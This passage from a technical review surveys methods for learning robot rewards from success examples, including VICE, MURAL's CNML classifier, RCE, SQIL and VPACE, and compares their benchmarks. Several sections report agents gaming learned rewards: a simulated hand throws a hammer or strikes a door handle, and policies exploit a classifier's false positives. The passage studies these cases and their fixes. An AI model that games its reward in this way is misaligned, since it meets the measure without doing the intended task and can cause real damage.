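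The real arm learned to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200, while SQIL learned neither. Collecting the 50 examples for each main and extra task took less than a minute. But the setting was simple, because the arm moved along a line for the drawer and in a plane for the door, and a printed marker gave the position of each.

The number of examples mattered more for VPACE than it did in LAEO's pushing test. On the insertion task, cutting the examples from 200 to 100 lowered performance slightly, and cutting them to 10 lowered it a lot. On a task of unstacking and restacking blocks, VPACE with 10 examples still did far better than the methods without extra tasks.

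The extra tasks seem to account for most of the improvement. VPACE receives more information than competing methods: about 1,000 examples for a typical block task, along with hand-written sequences such as reach, lift, then main task. A version with a learned discriminator in place of constant rewards usually took longer to learn but eventually did about as well, so dropping the reward model wasn't necessary for success here.

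Two comparisons suggest that success examples are useful in themselves. An agent given the same extra tasks, but with all-or-nothing true rewards instead of examples, never learned to insert or restack blocks. Examples let a value network learn what success is worth before the agent first succeeds, which true rewards alone do not. Adding full demonstrations to the success examples lowered the agent's best performance, probably because it then received as much reward in intermediate states as at the end.

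Success examples don't specify how to reach the goal, and some simulated agents took advantage of this. A simulated hand learned to drive in a nail by throwing the hammer, and to open a door by hitting the handle without grasping it. Ablett and colleagues warn that such movements would almost certainly cause damage in reality. When they changed the controls so that the hand could move only in small steps, it learned more careful movements. All their tests used numerical states instead of images, and the success examples in each task looked broadly alike, so it is unknown how well VPACE would handle several distinct ways to succeed.

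## Classifiers that keep track of uncertainty, 2019 to 2021

VPACE leads an agent to its first success through easier tasks, which someone has to choose and provide examples for. In 2021, Li and colleagues tried to remove the need for these tasks by changing the classifier. Their method, MURAL, gives a moderate score to states the agent has hardly visited, so the agent earns reward for exploring before it has ever succeeded. Other researchers did the opposite and withheld reward from states the classifier might be wrong about. Rewarding uncertain states encourages exploration but can also reward the classifier's mistakes. Withholding reward reduces that risk but can leave the agent with too little incentive to explore.

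### A reward with no slope

The maze in which VICE got stuck is a square of 8 by 8 units with a zigzag path to the goal. The agent is a point whose state is its two coordinates and whose action is a velocity. Li and colleagues mapped the rewards from different classifiers across the square. A classifier trained to convergence scored nearly every state short of the goal close to zero, so the agent had no direction to follow. With weight decay (a penalty on large network weights) or early stopping, the reward rose smoothly, but towards a false peak. According to Robohub's *Making RL tractable by learning more informative reward functions* (2021), a summary of the work, this peak lies just across the last wall from the goal.

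Both faults arise because the classifier receives coordinates but no information about walls. A smooth score spreads from the goal through the wall, while a score that drops sharply enough to stop at the wall is flat on the agent's side. Adjusting the smoothness therefore tends to replace one fault with the other.

Generative adversarial networks have the same problem with flat scores, as Li and colleagues note. There, the generator improves by changing its images in whatever direction raises the discriminator's score. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that this signal can vanish. If the real and generated images form two separate sets, there is a discriminator that classifies all of them correctly and has a slope of zero at every one. If the trained discriminator differs from this perfect one by less than ε, in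 value and slope combined, the gradient that reaches the generator is smaller than

M ε / (1 − ε)

where M limits how strongly the images respond to the generator's weights. For ε = 0.01, the gradient is at most about 1% of M, and this limit falls as the discriminator improves. Good images do not necessarily prevent the problem. Arjovsky and Bottou trained new discriminators against generators at several stages, including one whose images looked remarkably good, and the discriminators reached perfect accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps.

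An agent that has never succeeded meets the theorem's condition, because the states it has visited don't overlap with the success examples. The consequences differ slightly because the agent compares the rewards of those states instead of following the classifier's gradient. If the rewards are all near zero, the agent wanders and may still reach the goal by luck, whereas a generator without a gradient stops changing.

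Using the logarithm of the score doesn't solve the problem either. Arjovsky and Bottou found that a common change to the generator's cost function replaces vanishing gradients with unstable ones. The logarithm in VICE's reward poses a similar risk because it magnifies meaningless differences between tiny scores.

### Measuring distance in steps

Measuring distance in steps is one way to get a useful slope, since a wall then makes the distance longer. *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues, 2019) defines the dynamical distance from one state to another as the average number of steps the policy took between them, in episodes that passed through both. To learn it, the program picks two states from the same episode, at steps i and j, and trains a network to predict j − i. The reward is minus the predicted distance to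 the goal. For an agent that always steps right in the corridor, the reward rises from −9 in cell 1 to 0 in cell 10.

This average leaves out episodes that never reach the goal. Suppose a risky route reaches the goal in two steps with probability 1% and otherwise ends in a trap, while a safe route always takes three steps. The dynamical distance is 2 by the risky route and 3 by the safe one, so an agent that simply moves to reduce the distance chooses the risky route. Hartikainen and colleagues instead have the agent minimise the sum of the distances over the whole episode, so every step spent in the trap adds to the total. This requires the network to predict a large distance from the trap, although no episode in its training data leads from there to the goal. Simply moving to reduce the distance also failed in a simulated valve-turning task with no such randomness, and Hartikainen and colleagues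 say they do not fully understand why.

The network can learn distances only to states that the agent has reached. A success image is therefore an unreliable goal if it shows a state the agent has never reached, so Hartikainen and colleagues have a person choose the goal from the agent's recent states. If the corridor agent has never got past cell 4, the person picks cell 4. The agent learns to go there quickly and spends the rest of the episode wandering nearby. This may take it to cell 6, which the person can choose next.

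A real robot hand with nine joints learned in this way to turn a valve by 180 degrees from 32-by-32-pixel images. Training took 8 hours, and a person made ten choices during the first four hours. The result was comparable to VICE's with 20 success images. But a person has to be available during training, and the distances have to come from recent experience because they depend on how the current policy moves.

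### Even odds for unfamiliar states

MURAL keeps the success examples and changes how the classifier scores states it knows little about. It uses conditional normalized maximum likelihood (CNML), a method from statistics and information theory. To score a state s, CNML goes through three steps:

1. Add s to the training data as a success, refit the classifier, and record the probability a that it now gives to s being a success.
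2. Take that copy out, add s as a failure instead, refit the classifier, and record the probability b that it now gives to s being a failure.
3. Divide a by a + b, so that the probabilities of the two labels add up to 1.

If s resembles many known failures, the classifier can't fit the new label in the first refit without misclassifying those failures, so a is small and the score is low. If s is unlike anything in the data, the classifier can fit either label, so a and b are both close to 1 and the score is close to 1/2. An ordinary classifier is fitted only once, and its output for an unfamiliar state depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

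*Amortized Conditional Normalized Maximum Likelihood* (Zhou and Levine, 2020) explains in what sense this answer is optimal. Suppose we later learn the true label of s. The regret is the log-probability of that label under the classifier refitted with it, minus its log-probability under the original prediction. CNML minimizes the larger of the two possible regrets, one for each label. This guarantee applies to predicting one label and does not ensure that an agent will explore well.

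In the corridor, a classifier can store a separate probability for each cell. Let G be the number of success examples in a cell and N the number of the agent's visits, all labelled as failures. With one more success, the best fit for the cell is a = (G + 1)/(N + G + 1). With one more failure, it is b = (N + 1)/(N + G + 1). Dividing a by a + b gives the theorem that Li and colleagues prove for this tabular case:

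p = (G + 1) / (N + G + 2)

| State | G | N | a | b | CNML score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 10, before the first visit | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1/6 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| Any other unvisited cell | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Another cell after 98 visits | 0 | 98 | 1/99 | 1 | 1/100 |
| Cell 10 after 93 visits | 5 | 93 | 6/99 | 94/99 | 6/100 = 0.06 |

The first row also illustrates the guarantee. The regret is 0.15 whether cell 10 turns out to be a success (log 1 − log(6/7)) or a failure (log(1/6) − log(1/7)).

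Where there are no success examples, the score is 1/(N + 2). This is a form of count-based exploration, an older technique that gives an agent a bonus for states it has seldom visited. Suppose the corridor agent has visited cells 1 to 4 98 times each and then steps into cell 5 for the first time. Cell 5 now scores 1/3 and the others 1/100. Value learning leads the agent to return to cell 5, and from there it soon reaches cell 6 by chance, which is more rewarding still because it is unvisited. The explored region grows in this way until it includes cell 10.

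The corridor agent only learns that cell 5 has a high reward after stepping into it. The rewards also don't rise gradually from cell 5 to cell 9, since all unvisited cells score 1/2. So in the tabular case, CNML makes the agent search thoroughly but doesn't guide it towards the goal.

### When success becomes familiar

The last row of the table describes an agent that has learned the task. After 93 visits, cell 10, the goal, scores 0.06, which is less than any other cell with 14 or fewer visits. An agent that always went to the cell with the highest score would leave the goal for cells it had visited less often. In the long run it would visit cell 10 about six times as often as each of the other nine cells, because G + 1 is 6 in cell 10 and 1 elsewhere. It would therefore spend only about 40% of its time at the goal, and all the scores would keep falling towards zero.

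This is a more severe form of VICE's false-negative problem. With equally weighted classes, VICE's ideal discriminator never scores cell 10 below 0.5, but the tabular formula can, because the visits accumulate while the number of success examples stays the same.

MURAL restores the floor by building the classifier's data from equal numbers of successes and stored states, 1,024 of each in the experiments. Because the user supplies only 150 success examples, each appears about seven times. If all the examples are in cell 10, the formula gives that cell a score of 0.71 when 40% of the stored states are there, and 0.5 when all of them are. VICE's balanced discriminator would give nearly the same scores.

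The two classifiers still differ on cells that rarely appear in the data. A cell that makes up a thousandth of the stored states appears about once among the 1,024, so it scores about 1/3 however long training has lasted. The exploration bonus therefore depends on a state's share of the experience instead of its total visits, and it never disappears. If an agent spent all its time at the goal, unexplored cells would score as high as the goal. In practice, the agent spends some time travelling to the goal, which keeps the goal's share of the buffer below 100% and its score above 0.5.

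MURAL's reward is the score itself, not its logarithm, so it is always positive. The agent therefore gains by prolonging an episode, as it does with GAIL's reward, so MURAL suits tasks in which episodes continue after success.

The formula also doesn't apply directly when states are continuous, because two visits almost never produce the same coordinates. If the network treated states separately, every new state would have N = 0 and score 1/2, but evidence about one state also affects the scores of its neighbours. Suppose the input is the cell number and the agent has visited only cells 1 to 4. A smooth network can't easily label cell 5 a success, because it is next to the failures. It can label cell 9 a success more easily, because that cell is next to the success examples. The scores may then rise from cell 5 to cell 9, which gives the agent the direction that the table lacks.

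The network determines how much the evidence at one state affects predictions at others. Zhou and Levine warn that a very flexible classifier can fit any label at the added state without changing its predictions elsewhere, so CNML returns even odds almost everywhere, even where the data support a reasonable guess. They show that penalizing large weights makes the predictions less cautious. But too strong a penalty would presumably bring back the false peak behind the wall.

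### One gradient step instead of a full refit

Exact CNML is far too slow for reinforcement learning because it trains the classifier to convergence twice for each state it scores. Scoring one state in the maze took 15 seconds, so an epoch of 1,000 steps would take more than four hours. Training a single agent would take over a month, according to Robohub.

The refits are all nearly the same problem, since the data differ by only one labelled state. Li and colleagues therefore use meta-learning, which Xie and colleagues had used to adapt a classifier to a new task from five images. Here, each "task" is a refit. The program takes n stored states and makes 2n tasks from them, with each state added to the data once as a success and once as a failure. It then looks for starting weights θ from which one gradient step gives a good fit:

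θ′ = θ − α ∇ L(data plus the labelled state, θ)

L is the classifier's loss and α is the step size. To score a new state, the program takes one such step for each label and normalises the two probabilities as before. It updates θ after every epoch, starting from the previous value. Scoring a state in the maze takes 0.009 seconds this way, and an epoch takes 39 seconds, compared with 23.5 for an ordinary classifier.

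Two further changes keep the added state from getting lost in a large data set. With 2,048 points and batches of 32, only one batch in 64 would contain the added state, so the program puts it in every batch with a correspondingly smaller weight. The loss also gives nearby points more influence than distant ones. A point at distance d from the added state has the weight

exp(−2.3 d/λ)

which is 10% at d = λ. In the zigzag maze, λ was 0.5, a sixteenth of the maze's width.

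This weighting probably helps MURAL avoid the false peak. Success examples across a wall lose most of their influence if they are more than 0.5 away, while the agent's visits to its own side of the wall count almost fully, so the score there falls as the agent keeps returning. But the weighting relies on straight-line distance between states, and Li and colleagues tuned λ separately for each task. Distances between coordinates can be informative, but those between raw pixels often reflect the position of the arm or the lighting. All the MURAL experiments used numerical states, and in the robotic hand task the classifier received only the object's position.

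Zhou and Levine had proposed another shortcut, which summarises the training data once as a probability distribution over the classifier's weights. Each refit then fits only the new state and penalises weights that are unlikely under this distribution. According to Robohub, the MURAL researchers found that this approach often scaled poorly on their problems.

### Where the direction comes from

One gradient step reproduced the exact scores fairly well in the parts of the maze that the agent had visited. More steps brought the result closer to exact CNML, but in this comparison exact CNML was just the inverse count, with no slope towards the goal. The useful slope therefore seems to come from the network's generalisation and from the limit of one step, which keeps the network from fitting each label in isolation. The theorem explains why MURAL explores, but not why it explores in the right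 direction.

Li and colleagues tested this with two ablations, which are experiments that remove part of a method. In the first, they took the single gradient step from ordinary weights instead of meta-trained ones, and the agent did much worse, so the approximation depends on meta-training. In the second, they trained the CNML classifier only on the agent's own states and added its score to the reward from an ordinary success classifier. The agent still received a novelty bonus, and the other classifier still used the success examples, but the agent performed poorly. This suggests that the classifier that measures uncertainty needs to be trained on the success examples too, although the result might also depend on how the two rewards were weighted.

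In another test, the researchers removed the generalisation by dividing the zigzag maze into a 16 by 16 grid and shuffling the coordinates, so that neighbouring cells no longer had similar inputs. MURAL still solved the maze in most runs, as the count theorem would suggest, but it did better with the original coordinates. VICE did not solve the shuffled version. Together, these experiments are good evidence that MURAL benefits from both the novelty bonus and the direction that similarity provides. MURAL also learned faster than VICE in its main simulated tests.

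In a navigation task, the MURAL agent went around the places where the VICE agent got stuck and had visited about 70% of the state space by the time its training converged. Li and colleagues take the unvisited 30% as a sign that the search is directed, because the agent mostly skipped states that led away from the examples.

The figure can also be read less favourably. A zigzag path passes through much of a maze, so even a well-directed agent has to cover a large share of it. Searching 70% of the states is feasible when a state has only two coordinates, but impossible for a robot with many joints, where nearly all the benefit has to come from the slope of the reward. The researchers did find such a slope for a simulated arm that lifts a ball. Rewards rose towards the target height even though the robot had never raised the ball that far.

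### Rewarding or withholding reward under uncertainty

MURAL treats unfamiliar states optimistically, as possible successes until visits show otherwise. A pessimistic method gives a reward only if the evidence for success is strong. Vecerik, Sushkov and colleagues used this method in *A Practical Approach to Insertion with Variable Socket Position* (2018), on a real robot that had to push a peg into a hole with 0.5 mm of clearance, or a flexible clip into its housing.

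Vecerik and colleagues used a success classifier that took images from a camera in the robot's hand, and they gave the agent a reward of 1 if the output was above 88%. The agent still occasionally found false positives. They suspected that the policy could exploit the classifier because it used the classifier's internal features as input. They stopped the exploitation by training a second classifier, keeping its features from the policy, and giving the reward only when both outputs were above 88%.

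Requiring both outputs to pass is the same as applying the threshold to the lower one. For example, if two classifiers give an unfamiliar state scores of 0.95 and 0.2, the state gets no reward. Taking the minimum doesn't help when both classifiers make the same mistake. The ensemble in Xu and Denil's walking task eventually failed this way.

The strict reward gave the robot no indication of whether it was getting closer to success, so Vecerik and colleagues guided it with 20 to 30 demonstrations of success, and as many of failure, for each task. The robot learned the harder task with less than 20 minutes of practice. A user who has only success examples can't provide this guidance.

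| Problem | Optimism about unfamiliar states | Pessimism about unfamiliar states |
|---|---|---|
| No slope before the first success | Helps, because new states pay more than old ones | Can worsen it by removing the reward for new states |
| False positives in unfamiliar states | Creates more of them, until visits lower their scores | Helps, unless all the classifiers are wrong together |
| Successes unlike the examples | Helps the agent to find them | May give them no reward |
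| The agent's successes labelled as failures | Doesn't help, and can draw the agent away from the goal | Can worsen it, because the lowest score counts |
| Failures that look the same as successes | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |

Another experiment by Li and colleagues illustrates the third row. In a two-sided maze, they gave the agent five success examples on the left. The environment also gave a true reward at five closer locations on the right, which were not among the examples. The MURAL agent first headed left but kept exploring in both directions, found the rewards on the right, and then concentrated on them. The VICE agent went left and got stuck.

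Optimism is safe only if the classifier keeps learning, so that failed visits lower the score. Pessimism is better with a fixed classifier, because an optimistic agent can collect the reward for an unfamiliar failure indefinitely. It is also better in offline learning, where the agent can't visit a state to find out whether its high score is justified. On a physical robot, optimism also means deliberately entering states whose effects nobody has checked. The MURAL experiments were all in simulation, so they didn't test this risk.

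Pessimism can cause trouble when scores are already too low, as they were for RCE on the bin-picking task.

Another difficulty with CNML is that it can give the same reward to an unvisited state and an ambiguous one. A cell with no data scores 1/2, and so does one with 50 success examples and 50 failed visits. Another visit to the first cell is informative. The second cell's state may not show whether the task is done, like an image of a door with a hidden latch, and further visits teach the agent little.

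An agent can also use uncertainty to choose where to practise, without making it the reward. Cho, Lee and Kim did this in *Outcome-directed Reinforcement Learning by Uncertainty & Temporal Distance-Aware Curriculum Goal Generation* (2023) with a method called OUTPACE, which uses meta-learned CNML to pick practice goals that are unfamiliar or resemble the success examples, and rewards the agent for reducing its distance to them in steps. They found that numerical errors in the CNML scores sometimes made places near the start or at the edge of the explored region look unfamiliar, so OUTPACE also prefers goals that are many steps from the start. It therefore combines CNML with a learned distance much like Hartikainen and colleagues'.

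The same researchers then replaced CNML with D2C, a single network with several outputs, described in *Diversify & Conquer* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2023). Training makes the outputs agree on the success examples and the agent's own states, but keeps them as independent as possible on states drawn at random from the whole state space. Where the agent has never been, some outputs are high and others low, and their average is near 1/2, as with CNML. The program computes this average in one pass through the network, with no gradient step for each state. However, it needs to know the limits of the state space to draw the random states. Drawing them is easy for coordinates in a maze, but random pixel values would almost never form a picture of anything a robot could encounter.

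## Head-to-head tests of the methods

The methods described so far differ in what the user has to supply and how they tend to fail, as the table shows. DAC is Kostrikov and colleagues' off-policy version of GAIL.

| Method | The user supplies | Negatives come from | Main assumption | Reward | Person needed during training | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL, DAC | demonstrations | the agent's behaviour | the expert is worth matching | discriminator output | no | irrelevant details separate the classes |
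| AIRL | demonstrations | the agent's behaviour | the true reward depends only on the state | one part of the discriminator | no | the reward may not carry over to a changed environment |
| Fixed classifier | labelled successes and failures | the labelled failures | the failures cover whatever the agent might prefer | log-probability of success | no | the agent exploits false positives |
| FLO | five success examples, plus labelled images of related tasks | the related tasks | the new task resembles the old ones | classifier output above a threshold | no | false positives above the threshold |
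| VICE | success examples | the agent's behaviour | user and agent visit states equally often | log-probability of success | no | flat or misleading before the first success, fading after it |
| VICE-RAQ | success examples | the replay buffer | an image shows whether the task is done | as for VICE | yes, 25 to 75 answers | overlooks successes that score low |
| AGILE | instructions paired with success states | the replay buffer, minus the top scorers | the discarded share contains the successes | 1 if the score is above 0.5 | no | false positives escape correction |
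| PURL | demonstrations | none (the buffer is unlabelled) | the class prior is known | discriminator output | no | the class prior changes as the agent improves |
| ORIL | demonstrations and recordings | none (the recordings are unlabelled) | the class prior is known | reward model output | no | no new experience corrects the errors |
| SQIL | demonstrations | none (the agent's steps earn 0) | demonstrated states are worth returning to | 1 or 0, by source | no | the agent's own successes lose value |
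| RCE | success examples | the replay buffer, with labels raised by predicted success | user and agent visit states equally often | none | no | no means of finding the first success |
| LAEO | success examples and recordings | random recorded states | user's visits match the recordings | none | no | improves on the recorded policy only once |
| VPACE | success examples for the main task and easier ones | none (the agent's steps earn −1) | the easier tasks lead to the main one | 1 or −1, by source | no | depends on well-chosen easier tasks |
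| Dynamical distances | choices of goal | none | recent experience gives the distances | minus the predicted number of steps | yes, about ten choices | wrong distances to states never reached |
| MURAL | success examples | the replay buffer | states that look alike are few steps apart | CNML score | no | too much to search when the state has many dimensions |

Few papers test more than two or three of these methods on the same tasks. The two broadest comparisons are in the 2021 papers that introduced RCE and MURAL, and in each the new method performed best.

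### RCE against methods that learn a reward

Eysenbach and colleagues compared the methods on seven simulated manipulation tasks. In five of them, a robot arm opens a drawer, pushes a puck, lifts an object, closes a box or moves an object into a bin. In the other two, a robot hand opens a door or hammers in a nail. Each method received 200 success examples per task. A program made the arm examples by putting the object in a finished position with the gripper on it, while the hand examples came from the last 50 steps of human demonstrations.

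RCE had a higher return on all seven tasks than VICE, DAC, ORIL, PURL and SQIL, and than versions of some of these methods that trained the reward first and then kept it fixed. SQIL was the next best, but it made progress only on the two easiest tasks, where it learned more slowly than RCE. No method except RCE made any progress on bin picking or hammering.

In three further tasks the agent saw camera images. Two involved reaching for an object whose position or size changed between attempts, and all the rival methods made some progress on these, though they learned more slowly than RCE. On the third, clearing an object off a table, only RCE improved. Eysenbach and colleagues cite the reaching results as evidence that their versions of the rival methods worked. This evidence is weak, because the harder tasks all require the robot to move something and reaching does not.

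The learning curves show returns instead of success rates. For bin picking, the return measures how far the object moved horizontally towards the centre of the bin, and for the box, how far the lid moved horizontally towards the centre. A robot that shoved the object towards the bin without lifting it would therefore earn some return. The rivals' flat curves are strong evidence of failure, since they did not manage even that, but a high curve is weaker evidence that RCE finished the task than a high success rate would be.

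### MURAL against VICE and exploration bonuses

Li and colleagues chose tasks in which success is hard to find: a zigzag maze, a spiral maze, three robot arm tasks (pushing a puck, opening a door and lifting a ball), a maze for a four-legged ant, and a task in which a robot hand repositions an object on a table. They gave VICE and MURAL 150 success examples each and ran every method five times.

The experiments compared MURAL with VICE, dynamical distances, a sparse true reward, a reward based on straight-line distance to the goal, and three methods that reward exploration. One of these three added a novelty bonus to VICE, computed from exact visit counts in the two point mazes and from a network's prediction errors on the arm and hand tasks. The other two rewarded curiosity or rarely visited states and ignored the success examples. MURAL learned faster than VICE and dynamical distances and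 often reached a higher success rate. It did about as well as the straight-line reward or better, but that reward is easy to beat in a maze because it leads the agent into walls.

An attempt counted as a success only if it ended close to the target. The door, for example, had to be within 0.035 radians (2 degrees) of the desired angle. Li and colleagues also plotted the remaining distance to the goal. By that measure, several competing methods seemed to improve steadily, but many of those agents were stuck in places near the goal that did not lead to it. The choice of measure can change how good VICE looks, even within one experiment.

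VICE received a fair amount of tuning. The appendix lists 12 combinations of settings for it on every task, including mixup and weight decay, compared with 4 to 12 for MURAL and only 4 for dynamical distances. For the two point mazes, the chosen VICE setting included weight decay, which smooths the reward and can create the false peak behind the wall in the zigzag maze. A person normally picks the goals for dynamical distances, but in these tests the program supplied the true goal from the start, before the agent had ever reached it. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the method performs when a person chooses the goals.

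### Rivals run by the competition

In both papers, the people who developed the new method also ran the old ones. This could favor the new method even without bad faith, because people who develop a method on a set of tasks fix the failures they notice there, and they rarely spend as long fixing someone else's method.

The appendix to RCE shows how much results can depend on implementation choices. Eysenbach and colleagues built VICE, DAC, ORIL and PURL from the published code for DAC and varied three things: the loss, a penalty on steep gradients in the discriminator, and the absorbing state that DAC adds when an episode ends. They treat VICE and AIRL as the same algorithm, so the curve they label VICE comes from DAC's code without the gradient penalty or the absorbing state. The appendix lists no smoothing for VICE's discriminator, although smoothing by mixup had greatly helped VICE on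 the door and ball tasks in Singh and colleagues' simulations.

DAC kept its absorbing state, which may have hurt its performance. Ablett and colleagues later removed absorbing states from all their methods because these states caused serious errors in the learned values when episodes ended only because time ran out. Episodes in the RCE tests had a fixed length of 151 steps for the seven-task benchmark's arm tasks and 200 for the hand.

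ORIL and PURL were further from their intended use. Both are designed for demonstrations but received success examples. They also ran with a class prior of η = 0.5, which assumes that half of the stored states are positive. This can be reasonable with demonstrations, but with success examples the true share is close to zero at the start of training. If the discriminator classified about a share η of the stored states as successes, as the loss encourages, it mislabeled roughly half of an untrained agent's failures.

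DAC, AIRL and SQIL also come from work on learning from demonstrations, so VICE was the only named competing method designed for success examples. Even so, SQIL did better with success examples than with states from demonstrations.

RCE had two advantages. It used ten-step returns, which had helped it greatly, while SQIL did not. Eysenbach and colleagues also changed how RCE combines its two classifiers for bin picking, one of the two tasks where no rival made progress, and this substantially improved its performance. These advantages don't cast doubt on what RCE learned to do, but they make the size of its lead a poor guide to how much better the idea is.

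Five runs per method are enough to establish a large difference but not a moderate one. Suppose one method succeeds in four of its five runs and another in two. If the methods were equally good and the six successes fell at random, a gap at least this wide would appear about half the time. If one method succeeds in all five runs and the other in none, the corresponding probability is 0.8%. The rivals' complete failure on bin picking and hammering is therefore unlikely to be bad luck, though this calculation doesn't identify the cause.

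### A partial rerun with a different winner

Ablett and colleagues, who belong to a different group, came closest to an outside check when they tested RCE, SQIL and DAC on tasks that included the seven from the RCE benchmark. In their own implementation, SQIL beat RCE on almost every task, which reverses the original ranking.

Ablett and colleagues traced part of the reversal to implementation details. The original SQIL trains its Q-values with a squared error. They report that the SQIL in the RCE tests used a classification loss, although the appendix to RCE describes the standard loss. When they reran the published code and gave that version of SQIL ten-step returns, its results became nearly identical to RCE's. Their own SQIL, with the squared error, did better on average than both.

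In this last comparison, the loss was not the only change. The arm tasks originally gave the agent only the positions of the gripper and the object, without their speeds or whether the gripper was open. Ablett and colleagues added the gripper's opening and the two previous observations, and they enlarged the set of success examples by adding small random changes. Their version of RCE included the same changes but still performed worse than SQIL.

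Their DAC also differs from the one that did very poorly in the RCE tests. The original DAC uses the expert's data only to train the discriminator, while Ablett and colleagues also trained the Q-network on the success examples, as SQIL does. When they added easier tasks and the value penalty, this version eventually did about as well as VPACE, which uses SQIL's constant rewards. RCE with the same easier tasks often did far worse than either.

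The rerun isn't neutral, because VPACE builds on SQIL. Ablett and colleagues say they chose SQIL as the base because it did best in their tests. That is a good reason, but they also had more cause to make SQIL work well than the other methods. They did not test MURAL, or VICE under that name.

No study seems to have tested RCE and MURAL on the same tasks, so there is no direct evidence on which is better. How they work suggests that MURAL would probably do better where the agent never reaches the goal by chance, and that RCE would probably do better where the agent sometimes succeeds but states that look alike can be many steps apart.

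Two smaller results show that optimism and novelty don't always help. Eysenbach and colleagues started RCE's classifier with a high score for everything, a crude way to make unfamiliar states attractive, and saw no improvement. Ablett and colleagues added a novelty bonus to SQIL and found it did no better than SQIL alone. They suspect the agent pursued the bonus instead of the task. Neither test used CNML, whose scores also depend on the success examples, so MURAL might still have done better on those tasks.

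### Why results for VICE disagree

VICE's results vary more than those of any other method in the table, and it did very badly in one further test. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) tested reward learning by training an agent on some objects while learning a reward, then using that reward to train new agents on different objects. The simulated tasks were picking up and placing objects, turning taps, and opening cabinet doors. The paper's version of VICE-RAQ never succeeded on any of the three, even with unlimited queries to the simulator about success.

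| Test | Version of VICE | Success examples | Measure | Result for VICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | on-policy, with actions | 500 to 10,000 | final distance | beat a fixed classifier on all three tasks |
| Singh and colleagues, in simulation | off-policy, with mixup | 10 | success rate | solved pushing, mixed on the door and the ball |
| Eysenbach and colleagues | DAC's code, no gradient penalty | 200 | return | some progress at reaching, behind SQIL on the harder tasks |
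| Li and colleagues | off-policy, tuned for each task | 150 | success rate | slower than MURAL, stuck in mazes |
| Mu and colleagues | VICE-RAQ, unlimited answers | extended by the simulator's answers | success rate | no success |

The number of examples doesn't explain the pattern, since VICE solved an image-based pushing task with only 10 examples. Differences between versions of VICE probably explain some of it. Eysenbach and colleagues equate VICE with AIRL, Ablett and colleagues describe it as GAIL applied to success examples, and Li and colleagues describe a classifier whose log-probability is the reward. These choices affect how smooth the reward is, whether it is positive or negative, and how fast it fades.

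The papers also compared VICE with different methods. Fu and colleagues compared it mainly with a fixed classifier and a sparse reward, both of which it was meant to improve on. Later papers compared it with methods built to remedy its weaknesses, on tasks that expose them. The results don't conflict, because VICE can be better than a fixed classifier and worse than MURAL.

The most important difference is probably what the agent has to do before it first succeeds. When an ant crawls towards a target in the open, each step makes its state more like the success examples, so even a rough discriminator can guide it. In a maze, resemblance to the success examples can mislead it. In bin picking, the object's position doesn't become more like the success examples until the robot moves the object.

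The success examples for bin picking may even have led the discriminator to reward the wrong behavior. They all show the gripper around the object in the target bin, so a discriminator that relies partly on the gripper's position would reward the robot for moving an empty gripper there. Retraining the discriminator on those attempts should eventually remove this reward, but it would not teach the robot to fetch the object first.

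The test by Mu and colleagues helps separate this problem from the false negatives that also affect VICE. Because the simulator answered every query correctly, the classifier did not have to treat the agent's real successes as failures. It still failed while learning the reward on the first set of objects, before any reuse. Mu and colleagues suggest that the classifier gave too little guidance early on, when nearly all states are far from success and score low.

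Their own method, DrS, avoids this by splitting a task into stages, such as grasping an object, bringing it to the goal and holding still. Hand-written checks detect which stage the robot has reached. For each stage, a discriminator learns to distinguish attempts that got further from those that did not, and its output guides the robot towards the next stage. When Mu and colleagues reduced the picking task to a single stage, the learned reward also failed to train new agents. That version learned from whole attempts labelled as successes or failures, so VICE may have failed on these tasks more because it had no signal for partial progress than because of anything specific to its design.

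## Success classifiers and video reward models on robots, 2022 to 2026

Luo and colleagues released the software package SERL in 2024 so that other researchers wouldn't have to build a robot-training system from scratch. It supports three kinds of reward: a hand-written formula, a fixed success classifier, and VICE. It doesn't include RCE or MURAL, although both beat VICE in their own benchmarks. The formula suits tasks in which the robot's own position shows whether it has succeeded. When the robot inserts a circuit board, for example, the gripper's position is enough, provided the board doesn't slip. For most other tasks, either the fixed classifier or VICE's classifier computes the reward, log p(e=1|s), from images.

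MEDAL++ and REBOOT (both 2023) used VICE and let the robot practise mostly alone. HIL-SERL (2024) and PAKT (2026) used fixed classifiers and kept a person beside the robot to correct it. This division makes sense because VICE corrects false positives automatically, while with a fixed classifier someone has to notice when the robot drifts towards a state that the classifier wrongly counts as success.

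### VICE for robots that practise alone

MEDAL++, the system in *Self-Improving Robots*, trains one policy to do a task and another to undo it. The two take turns, so nobody has to reset the scene after every attempt. The user records a few demonstrations, and MEDAL++ uses the last states of each as success examples for VICE. The earlier states are positive examples for a second discriminator, which rewards the policy that undoes the task for returning the scene to states from which the task can be practised.

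GAIL could also have learned from the demonstrations, but it rewards the robot for copying the person's actions as well as the resulting states. The robot's neural network needs time to process each image, so its best action may differ from what a person did in the same situation. VICE compares only states, so the robot can choose its own actions.

Early in training, an accurate discriminator gives almost no reward anywhere, so MEDAL++ makes its discriminator less sharp with mixup, random crops and shifts of the images, and spectral normalisation, which limits how quickly the network's output can change as its input changes. On four tasks with a real arm, including hanging a cloth on a hook and inserting a peg, practice raised the success rate by 30–70% over behavioural cloning. The policy also kept imitating the demonstrated actions during practice, so the improvement can't be attributed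 to the learned reward alone.

Hu, Rovinsky and colleagues (2023), in *REBOOT*, trained a four-fingered hand with 16 joints to turn an object in its palm to a desired pose. A person supplied 400 success images per task by placing the object in the hand. Hu and colleagues describe instability and mode collapse as common problems with adversarial methods such as VICE. (Mode collapse is a term from image generation, where it means that the generator produces only a few kinds of image.) They found two remedies essential: mixup and a gradient penalty, which adds this term to the discriminator's loss:

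10 × (‖∇D(x)‖ − 1)²

Here ∇D(x) is the slope of the discriminator's output as the image x changes. The penalty pushes the size of this slope towards 1, which discourages both sudden jumps and flat regions. The version of VICE that did worse than RCE apparently used neither remedy, so that benchmark probably understates how well VICE can work on a robot.

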